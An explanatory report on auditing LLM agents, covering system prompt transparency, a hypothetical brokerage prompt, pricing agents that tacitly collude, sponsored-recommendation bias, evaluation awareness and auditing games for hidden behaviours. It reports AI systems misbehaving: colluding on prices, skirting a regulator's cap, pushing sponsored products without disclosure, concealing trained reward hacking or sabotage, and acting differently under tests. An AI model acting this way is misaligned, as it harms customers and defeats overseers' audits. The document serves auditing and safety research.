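*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a workable definition of a contradiction: two instructions conflict if nobody could satisfy both at once. "Respond in English" conflicts with "Respond in French", but a vague instruction to be helpful conflicts with almost nothing. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy that ranks the developer's core rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's above the user's. This ranking doesn't settle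 which instruction the agent should follow when two in the same layer conflict.

Mason's *Arbiter* (2026) shows how to search for conflicts systematically. Mason divided the prompt of one version of Claude Code into 56 blocks, which makes 1,540 possible pairs, and found 21 cases of interference. Four were direct contradictions about a to-do list tool, which the general instructions said to use always and the instructions for saving and submitting code said never to use. The prompt did not describe the second rule as an exception to the first, though a human reader might take it as one. An ordinary program could have found 20 of the 21 cases by looking for rules that cover the same situation and demand opposite things, so this check takes little compute. However, *Imperative Interference* (2026) points out that the check examines only the text, not what the agent does when it meets the contradiction.

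### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Two large developers have published the prompts of their chatbots voluntarily. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. (OpenAI and Google do publish the code of their coding agents, including prompts.)

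Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, along with earlier versions, so outsiders can see when the rules change. Willison found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, which appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing the company. His automated summary also lists a less-noticed change, the removal of rules against inviting users to continue the conversation.

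The published text is incomplete, though. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, it is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and none of these prompts apply to businesses that use Claude through the API. Willison adds that the tool descriptions are missing, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompts either.

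xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after unauthorised changes to them had caused public incidents. One of its engineers wrote that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. But when Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing a sentence that Willison could not find anywhere in the published history. He called the manual publication process inadequate and urged the company to update the public copy automatically. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, although the company had updated its coding agent's code that same month. Grok's prompts may have stayed the same for ten months, but it is more likely that xAI stopped publishing them.

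An outsider can't confirm that either company is using the system prompt it published. They can extract the prompt from the live service and compare it with the published text, but a mismatch could come from an unpublished block, a recent edit or a mistake by the model. Signed measurements of the running prompt would settle the question, but neither company appears to publish them.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies

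Operators have some good reasons to keep prompts private. Someone who can read the safety rules can look for gaps in them, and a competitor can copy months of work. Neumann and colleagues also mention *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Knowing the prompt's exact wording could help the attacker write instructions that the model will follow.

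System prompts often leak, as the public collections show, so an operator whose security depends on nobody reading its prompt has a weak defence. Publishing a prompt can still do harm, because a leaked copy may be old or incomplete, while publication would give every attacker the current one.

A stronger reply is that the reasons for secrecy apply to some instructions much more than to others. Publishing the brokerage prompt's list of signs of a hijacked account would help thieves. But clients have an obvious interest in knowing which funds the prompt tells the agent to recommend, and keeping that secret mainly protects the brokerage from complaints.

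Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that most accepted both sides of this argument. About 89% wanted some transparency, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. About 73% considered security risks a valid objection to publishing prompts, so at least 61% must have held both views. Only 27% preferred to see the complete prompt, and 23% preferred a summary. One participant wanted to see the prompt when an AI gives legal, medical or financial guidance.

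The sample was small, and about nine in ten participants used AI at least weekly, so they may not represent a brokerage's clients. Lin and colleagues also overstate one result when they write that over 70% named trust as the central reason for wanting transparency, because participants could choose any number of ten reasons and chose about five on average.

Lin and colleagues propose that operators submit their prompts to independent auditors for confidential review before deployment. A prompt that met the standard could receive a public certificate, and the operator of one that failed would get a detailed report and advice on fixing it. Clients would learn that someone without a stake in the product had read the prompt, and its wording would stay hidden from attackers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to developers. As the Future of Life Institute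 notes, signatories must include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the AI Office, not to the public, and it doesn't cover a prompt that the brokerage writes later.

Confidential review is the best of these options for the brokerage, but clients would have to trust an auditor whose reasoning they couldn't check. The certificate would also lapse in practice as soon as someone edited the prompt. The auditor could reduce the need for trust by publishing a summary of every instruction that affects recommendations, fees or orders, and keeping only the security rules confidential.

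### Six lines for the brokerage's agent

Suppose the brokerage gives the auditor this invented prompt, which is far shorter than a real one.

| Line | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are an AI assistant for our clients. If they ask, say that you are not human. | Protective: identity transparency |
| 2 | Use the fund-search tool to find funds that match the client's goals. | None: core logic |
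| 3 | Never place an order until the client has confirmed the fund and the amount. | Protective: action safety, user agency |
| 4 | Recommend funds from the preferred list first. | Depends on the list |
| 5 | Keep answers short, and leave out fees unless the client asks. | Problematic: truthfulness |
| 6 | Place rebalancing orders at once, without asking the client. | Problematic: action safety, user agency |

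Rebalancing means buying and selling to restore a client's chosen mix of investments, so line 6 contradicts line 3. If the brokerage's 2,000 test conversations included no rebalancing, its claim about confirmed orders could be true of the tests even though the agent would break line 3 by following line 6. The auditor should ask whether clients consent to rebalancing in advance. If they do, the brokerage can rewrite line 3 to state the exception.

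Line 5 is a problem even though it contains no lies, because a client who doesn't know that funds charge different fees won't think to ask about them. The first half of the line is harmless, so the brokerage could fix the instruction by deleting the second half.

The prompt has no protective instructions on truthfulness, privacy, unsafe requests, harm prevention or fairness. The auditor would therefore test what the agent does if a client asks about somebody else's account or wants to put their rent money into one share. AISPA's general dimensions don't cover some duties that matter in finance, such as disclosing a conflict of interest, so the auditor needs to add them to the checklist.

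Line 4 is the hardest to label. It protects clients if an independent committee picks the cheapest suitable funds for the preferred list, but it steers them towards the brokerage's own products if the brokerage picks the funds that earn it the most. An auditor who had only this file could not tell which is true.

The definition of "preferred" may be in another layer. Suppose the recorded requests include a description of the fund-search tool that defines preferred funds as those that earn the firm the most revenue. The brokerage's second claim, that its system prompt contains no instruction to favour its own funds, is literally true of the six lines. But line 4 and the tool description together amount to an instruction to put the firm's revenue first. The auditor should reject the claim unless the brokerage changes the list, and should print the definition of "preferred" next to line 4 in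 the report.

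## Measuring what the agent does under its instructions

Suppose the brokerage deletes the words about leaving out fees from its prompt, fills the preferred list with cheap, suitable funds, and asks the auditor to approve the new text. Nothing in the text is objectionable, but that is weak evidence about how the agent treats clients. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a regulator who relies on prompts certifies what the developer intended. An instruction's effect can vary with its phrasing, the length of the conversation and the model. A provider could also write an exemplary prompt and train the model to behave differently.

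The clearest evidence comes from experiments with agents that set prices, because economists can calculate the competitive price and measure how far an agent departs from it.

### Tacit collusion

Firms collude explicitly when they agree to keep prices high, which competition law punishes. In *tacit collusion*, they keep prices high without an agreement. For example, either of two petrol stations facing each other in a remote town could win customers by cutting its price, but each has learned that the other will match the cut, so neither cuts and drivers pay more at both. Tacit collusion is largely legal, partly because it was thought to be very hard for people to sustain without talking to each other.

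Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that AI agents don't have this difficulty. They tested agents in a standard economic model called the Bertrand game. Two firms sell similar products that cost \$1 each to make, and in every round both choose a price. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sells

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

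units. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm.

Competition leads both firms to charge \$1.473, the price at which neither can gain by changing its own price alone. Each then earns \$22.30 a round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge \$1.925 and earn \$33.75 from each. But if two separate firms charge \$1.925 and one cuts its price to \$1.65, that firm's profit rises to about \$41 and the other's falls to about \$19. High prices therefore last only if something discourages the firms from undercutting each other.

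Riemer and colleagues measure collusion by the *profit gain*, which compares the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ with these two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - 22.30}{33.75 - 22.30}.$$

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly profits.

### Prompts that forbid collusion

The main experiments used two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. The copies played 300 rounds against each other, in 20 separate runs that started near the competitive price. In each round, an agent saw the earlier prices and its own sales and profits.

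The basic system prompt told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. A second version added that the agent must avoid both intentional and tacit collusion. Two longer versions kept this ban. One added Wikipedia's account of how cartels work, and the other added a warning that fines could be catastrophic for the business. The team also tried these four prompts on OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4.

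| System prompt | Small DeepSeek model: average price | Profit gain | GPT-5.4: average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | \$1.669 | 0.442 | \$1.554 | 0.202 |
| Maximise profit, avoid collusion | \$1.900 | 0.188 | \$1.474 | 0.000 |
| The same, with the account of cartels | \$2.068 | 0.013 | \$1.474 | 0.001 |
| The same, with the warning about fines | \$1.957 | 0.211 | \$1.474 | 0.000 |

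With the basic prompt, both models charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had asked them to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had reported the same result for models based on GPT-4, and attributed it partly to the agents avoiding price wars.

The ban hurt the small model's customers by raising its average price by 23 cents, yet the profit gain fell. The higher average price can't explain the fall, because two firms charging \$1.90 in every round would have earned almost as much as a monopolist. Riemer and colleagues attribute the fall to less rational pricing, and suggest that the extra text in the prompt confused the model. With the account of cartels, the price exceeded the monopolist's, yet the profit gain was almost zero. An auditor who recorded only the profit gain would have reported a success, so auditors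 should also measure what the client pays or loses.

For GPT-5.4, the same ban worked almost perfectly and brought the price down to the competitive level. Riemer and colleagues leave this result out of their conference slides. Under the heading "Prompts Are Not Enough", they write that prompts against collusion either make little difference or push prices towards monopoly levels, which is true only of the smaller model. The paper's conclusion that reasoning models largely override a firm's instructions is too broad, but the results do show that the same sentence can raise prices with one model and lower them with another, and that nobody could tell which from the prompt alone.

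Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Riemer and colleagues altered the small model's internal activations to make it price more or less competitively, which moved its average price between \$1.494 and \$1.766. They then asked another copy of the model to estimate the probability of collusion from the written reasoning. The estimate stayed between 32% and 34%, and a panel of seven models did no better at detecting the change. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5's reasoning closely matched the way it set prices, and it still kept them above the competitive level, so even an accurate explanation can fail to alert a reader.

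### Watching and vetoing the agents

An operator could add supervision to the prompt. Anto and Vazquez tested this in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, also at ICML 2026, using a repeated pricing game between two firms. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini. A simulated regulator could log the agent's decisions, require one revision or veto a price.

The best intervention differed from model to model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive benchmark, and revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the benchmark under every intervention, and in its notes it treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just below. An auditor therefore can't assume a control that works on one model will work on its replacement.

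Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes, public justifications and a form on which the agents disclosed their own conduct. The form was the clearest of the three, but none reliably revealed how an agent had interpreted the rule. The experiment concerned a regulator's interventions, so it is not direct evidence about prompts that forbid collusion.

### High prices and proof of collusion

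A high price harms customers whatever causes it, but it doesn't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion as pricing in which, if one agent undercut the other, the other would respond with cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. Riemer and colleagues assume that only collusion can produce profits above the competitive level. Their small model sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, which looks more like poor pricing than a successful cartel. To tell the difference, an auditor can take control of one firm, cut its price and see whether the other firm's agent retaliates.

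Tacit collusion may also be rarer in real markets than in games between two copies of one model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that when agents were instructed to value future profits, two agents raised prices by 22%, three by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. When language-model agents competed against an older kind of pricing algorithm, prices stayed near the competitive level. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets also have features that make coordination easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. Neither argument is enough to predict how a particular agent will behave, so a test needs a realistic mix of opponents.

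### Running the same cases with and without the prompt

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the outcome even if every version sounds innocent. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents choose how much of each of two products to make. The agents divided the market between them within two rounds when the prompt mentioned efficiency, but took five rounds to divide it partially when the prompt mentioned beating the competitor. The evidence is weak because each version apparently ran only once, for ten rounds. The prompts also differed in at least five phrases, so nobody can tell which phrase mattered.

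A better experiment changes one thing at a time. The auditor first writes a fixed set of cases and decides what to count, such as the share of conversations in which the agent recommends one of the brokerage's own funds. The auditor then runs the agent on those cases with the full prompt, without the prompt, and with a single instruction removed, keeping the model, temperature, tools and prices the same. Answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to repeat each version many times. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which version produced them.

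In this invented example, the auditor tests the brokerage's original six-line prompt. Each case offers the agent two equivalent funds, one of which belongs to the brokerage, so an impartial agent would pick the brokerage's fund about half the time.

| Version | Conversations | Brokerage's fund recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 400 | 70% |
| Without line 4 (recommend the preferred list first) | 400 | 59% |
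| Without line 5 (keep answers short, leave out fees) | 400 | 67% |
| No prompt | 400 | 58% |

With 400 conversations per version, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two versions is about seven percentage points. Removing line 4 lowers the rate by 11 points, so that line almost certainly has an effect. The three-point drop without line 5 could easily be chance. Even with no prompt, the agent recommends the brokerage's fund 58% of the time, which is too far above 50% to be chance. The brokerage could therefore delete line 4 and still have a biased agent. The remaining bias must come from outside the prompt, perhaps from the model's training or the order in which the search tool lists funds.

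Removing one line at a time can miss instructions that duplicate each other. If line 4 and the tool description both told the agent to prefer the same funds, deleting only one might not change the agent's behavior, so the auditor would have to delete both. Testing every combination of six lines would take $2^6 = 64$ versions, so in practice the auditor tests the combinations that looked suspicious on reading the prompt.

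Removing the system prompt entirely may also remove the instruction to recommend funds, so replacing it with a short neutral instruction often makes a fairer comparison. The auditor needs the operator's help to run these comparisons, because an ordinary client can't edit the system prompt.

### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

Studies of advertising come closer to the brokerage's conflict of interest. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. The assistant had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type.

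Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those who seemed poor, a difference that an audit using only one type of customer would have missed.

The team then told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, frequently in over 90% of cases. An auditor reading the prompt would surely have labelled that instruction protective.

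In another test, the prompt gave the assistant a safe-sounding instruction to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice, nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time. The exception, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did. But in the flight tests, when it brought up a sponsored alternative, it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship, so a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

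### The May 2026 re-examination

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten open-weight models as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study. They conclude that the central claims hold up, but their results only partly agree with the original ones.

| Result | Wu and colleagues | Maier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models that recommended the dearer flight more than half the time | 18 of 23 | 3 of 12 |
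| GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned a sponsored flight after the user chose another airline | 73% to 86% | 11% |
| GPT-4o did the same | 66% to 92% | 79% |
| Assistants suggested payday lenders | At least 60%, except Claude 4.5 Opus | 96% on average for the open-weight models, 100% for the two OpenAI models |
| Well-off customers got more sponsored recommendations | On average, and for most models | For all ten open-weight models |

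Maier and colleagues also found a lower rate of sponsored recommendations for GPT-4o, at 45%. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the model behind that name. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Their strongest claim of agreement is doubtful because the two figures it compares probably measure different things. They estimated GPT-3.5's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight at 0.81, close to the original 0.86. Their figure is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, but the original figures all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. For instance, the original figure for Claude 4.5 Opus is 0.00. As a log-odds, that would mean 50%, but the model recommended the sponsored flight in only 28% of the main trials.

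Both studies used a language model as a judge to classify many of the answers, and the choice of judge also adds a lot of uncertainty. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 flight recommendations to three judges, the judges classified 47%, 65% and 71% of them as sponsored. In an early version of their software, the rate was 4.7% because the judge ran out of room to answer. An audit report should therefore name the judge and publish its instructions, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

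The customer's wording had the largest effect. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the sponsored rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, a system prompt to serve only the customer lowered the rate only from 45% to 26%. A test written by financial experts, who naturally ask for comparisons, could make the brokerage's agent look far more impartial than it would be with ordinary clients.

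### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. By the $3/n$ rule applied earlier to the brokerage's 2,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $3/300$, or 1%. (The 3 comes from the 95% confidence level, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$.) The auditor therefore can't rule out 1,000 bad outcomes in 100,000 similar sessions. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean trials. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the bound would be about $4.7/n$, or 1.6%.

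The same rule applies to checks on the auditor's own tools. Maier and colleagues counted payday-loan promotions by searching for keywords, which also catches replies that warn against a lender. They say a manual check of 30 replies puts this overcount below 2%, but even if all 30 were correct, the check would only support a bound of about 10%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that real sessions resemble them. If the 300 trials are really 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent tends to pass or fail a whole scenario, the auditor has learned little more than 30 trials would show, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

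Real clients also do things the test designers left out. Suppose 2% of the brokerage's clients are in financial distress, the tests include none of them, and the agent gives them harmful advice 60% of the time. That would be 1,200 bad outcomes in 100,000 sessions, which is above the bound even though the agent passed every test. People who want to make the agent misbehave are even harder to represent in the tests, because they keep trying until something works. The auditor can reduce these gaps by drawing test cases at random from real conversations, with the clients' data protected, and by reporting separate bounds for the groups most at risk.

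### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Riemer and colleagues raise this as a concern for their proposed certification of pricing agents, and compare it to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars polluted less during emissions tests than on the road. They don't measure how often it happens.

In a related experiment, the small DeepSeek model was told that the government was monitoring it. With the basic prompt, a warning that its behaviour was being monitored lowered the profit gain from 0.442 to 0.278, a difference that could be chance. With a prompt that hinted at cooperation between competitors, a warning that its thoughts were being monitored raised the gain from 0.323 to 0.621. These figures aren't rates of evaluation awareness, because the agents were told about the monitoring, but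 they show that a model doesn't always behave better when it is told it is being watched.

The effect on a clean result can be large. Suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other $(1-r)n$ tests say anything about ordinary use, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 2% if the model recognises half of the tests, and to 10% if it recognises nine in ten. The auditor doesn't know the share of tests recognised, $r$, and can't safely estimate it from the answers, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of recognition in the model's activations, which requires access to the weights.

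An auditor without that access can make the tests harder to recognise by using test clients that have ordinary account histories and make spelling mistakes, and by running some tests through the live service, with small real orders where the rules permit. If the agent behaves worse in real conversations than in similar tests, possible reasons include evaluation awareness and differences between the cases.

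### What querying can and cannot check

By sending inputs to the agent and reading its outputs, an auditor can check:

- whether a particular failure is possible
- how often the agent does something in a defined set of cases, within a stated margin of error
- whether it favours the operator's products over equivalent ones
- whether its advice changes with the client's wording or apparent wealth
- whether a pricing agent retaliates when a competitor undercuts it
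- how much one instruction matters, provided that the operator lets the auditor edit the prompt.

Querying alone can't establish:

- that a failure never happens
- how often the agent fails in kinds of cases that the tests left out
- whether a bias comes from the model's training, a hidden instruction or a tool, if the auditor can't change them separately
- what the operator intended
- whether the model recognised the test
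- whether training has left a harmful behaviour that only an unknown trigger sets off
- whether the agent will behave the same way after the next update.

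## Examining the weights for hidden behaviour

Suppose a fund company paid the developer to train the model the brokerage rents to favour the company's funds, and the model shows this preference only when a client mentions an inheritance. The brokerage might not know. The preference would not appear in the system prompt, and the auditor's tests would miss it unless one mentioned an inheritance. This is a *hidden behaviour*, a trained tendency that the model does not disclose and that rarely appears in ordinary use. It comes from the weights, so an auditor with access to them can look for it there.

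### Why an auditor can't read weights like a program

If a programmer had written the same preference into ordinary software, an auditor could search the code for the fund company's name or for a rule about inheritances. A file of weights contains only numbers. In each layer of the model, the computer multiplies a list of activations $h$ by a table of weights $W$ and applies a simple function $f$ to the result. Real layers have more parts, but in outline the next layer's activations are

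$$h' = f(Wh).$$

Each number in $h'$ depends on a whole row of weights and on every number in $h$. Training adjusts all the weights together in many small steps and leaves no record of what any of them is for. The preference would probably be spread over very many weights that also help the model do arithmetic and write French.

The auditor therefore has to run the model and study what happens. With enough access, an auditor can:

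- hold thousands of varied conversations with the model and search the transcripts for anything odd
- inspect the activations while the model answers
- change the activations and see how the answers change
- fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out a suppressed behaviour
- search the training data for text that could have taught the behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Activations are hard to interpret because each number usually helps to represent several concepts. For example, a toy model whose activations have only two numbers might represent fees as the direction (1, 0), risk as (0, 1) and the favoured fund company as (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1.2, 1.6) could then mean either 1.2 units of fees plus 1.6 of risk, or 2 units of the fund company.

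A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called *features*. It gives every feature $i$ a strength $z_i$, which is usually zero, and adds up the features in those proportions to get a reconstruction $\hat h$. A common way to train it is to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises the total strength of the features, weighted by $\lambda$. In the toy example, both readings reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for fees plus risk and $2\lambda$ for the fund company, so the SAE uses the fund-company reading.

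Researchers then label each feature by the texts that activate it. If a feature labelled with one company's name activated whenever a client mentioned an inheritance, the auditor would have a lead to follow up in conversation. It would only be a lead, because labels can be wrong and a model may represent a company without favouring it.

A *steering vector* lets the auditor change the activations. The auditor runs the model on two contrasting texts, such as an honest answer and a deceptive one, and subtracts the second text's activations from the first's to get a direction $v$. While the model answers a new question, the auditor adds $v$, multiplied by a number $\alpha$, to each activation at a chosen layer. If this works, the answers become more honest as $\alpha$ rises, but a large $\alpha$ makes them incoherent.

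Two other tools appear in the results below. The *logit lens* converts the activations of a middle layer into guesses at the next word, and an *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

### The 2025 auditing game

To test such tools, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking), and then trained it to conceal this objective.

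*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the exercise to improve the estimate, because they now know the answer.

Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to get around a model's training to conceal things. The auditor makes the model write the *user's* next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model has learned to conceal information when it answers as the assistant, but the user messages it writes may reveal what it learned in training.

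### Automated auditors, alone and pooled

Language models can play the same auditing game many times from the same starting point. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the game to an agent that could chat with the model being audited, search its training data and use interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one example, the agent used the interpretability tools and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it.

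A single agent won the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on a new game.

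A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review many suspicious transcripts. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, shows how much this review matters. They trained three copies of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. One auditor received these three copies and two harmless models without knowing which was which, along with about 2,100 automated test conversations for each.

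The auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual incriminating conversations from the other two, but the average scores hid them because even the harmless models misbehaved in many other small ways. An auditor should therefore read the worst transcripts and not rely on a summary.

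Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing, and the models sometimes wrote that they meant to sabotage Anthropic. Their sabotage was therefore easier to find than the secret fund preference.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is the largest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four different ways, to make 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion and encouraging users to become emotionally attached, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another argues against specific laws on AI, and a third gives entirely positive feedback, but only to researchers from Anthropic.

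The team planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many models would then state their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in their March summary that models trained on documents did this on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. The team therefore trained the models not to disclose their behaviour. The milder version of this training used answers that revealed nothing as examples. A stronger version, called KTO, also used revealing answers as examples of what to avoid.

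The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts at every model in each set-up, or 896 attempts per set-up. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | What it adds | Success rate |
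|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion (three set-ups) | The agent writes the first words of the answer, makes the model write the user's message, or has it continue plain text outside the chat format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations from an automated test suite | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes up to 100 varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
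| Scaffolded user sampling | The same help with user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The same help with prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | A steering vector meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
| SAEs, logit lens, activation oracles or steering towards confession (four set-ups) | A view of the activations, or a change to them | 38% to 39% on average |

The last figure is calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each type of model. If honesty steering is included, the five white-box tools average about 35%, the same as ordinary chat.

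How the team trained a model mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. In this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group and lowered it by three to four points in both KTO groups.

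The best tool, scaffolded text completion, leads only because of its results on models trained on documents. On those models it succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with the milder concealment and 82.6% with KTO, which means its average on models trained on conversations was only about 31%. The gap is unsurprising, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write more of them. An auditor examining a commercial model wouldn't know whether a hidden behaviour came from training on anything like these documents or conversations.

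Planting a behaviour can also leave unintended traces. In the first version of the benchmark, 11.2% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Many of the resulting models wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. The figures above come from experiments the team repeated after correcting the data and retraining the models.

### Good tools that don't help the agent

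Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded versions did better largely because they did this work for the agent and returned dozens of varied results at once.

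A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. As a result, they detected deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but detected the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering was worse because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

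Good evidence doesn't help if the auditing agent can't interpret it. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test answers. SAEs revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never formed the right hypothesis. A person who already knew the answer would have seen the connection immediately.

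When the agent did understand the evidence, a tool could greatly improve its results. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

A better auditor might narrow this gap, since Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that current tools such as activation oracles still bring no clear gains to auditing agents.

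### Whether black-box tools make white-box access unnecessary

Black-box tools can be more effective than looking inside a model and still be insufficient for a rigorous audit, so these results need not contradict *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The best black-box tool in AuditBench failed in 42% of attempts, even though the auditing agent had ten guesses at a behaviour known to be there. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

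The benchmark's black-box tools also require more access than a client of the brokerage has. A client can't set the agent's system prompt, write the start of its answer or make it continue text outside the chat format. An auditor would need the developer's permission to use the best-performing tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an audit needs more, which is a better question than which kind of access performs best.

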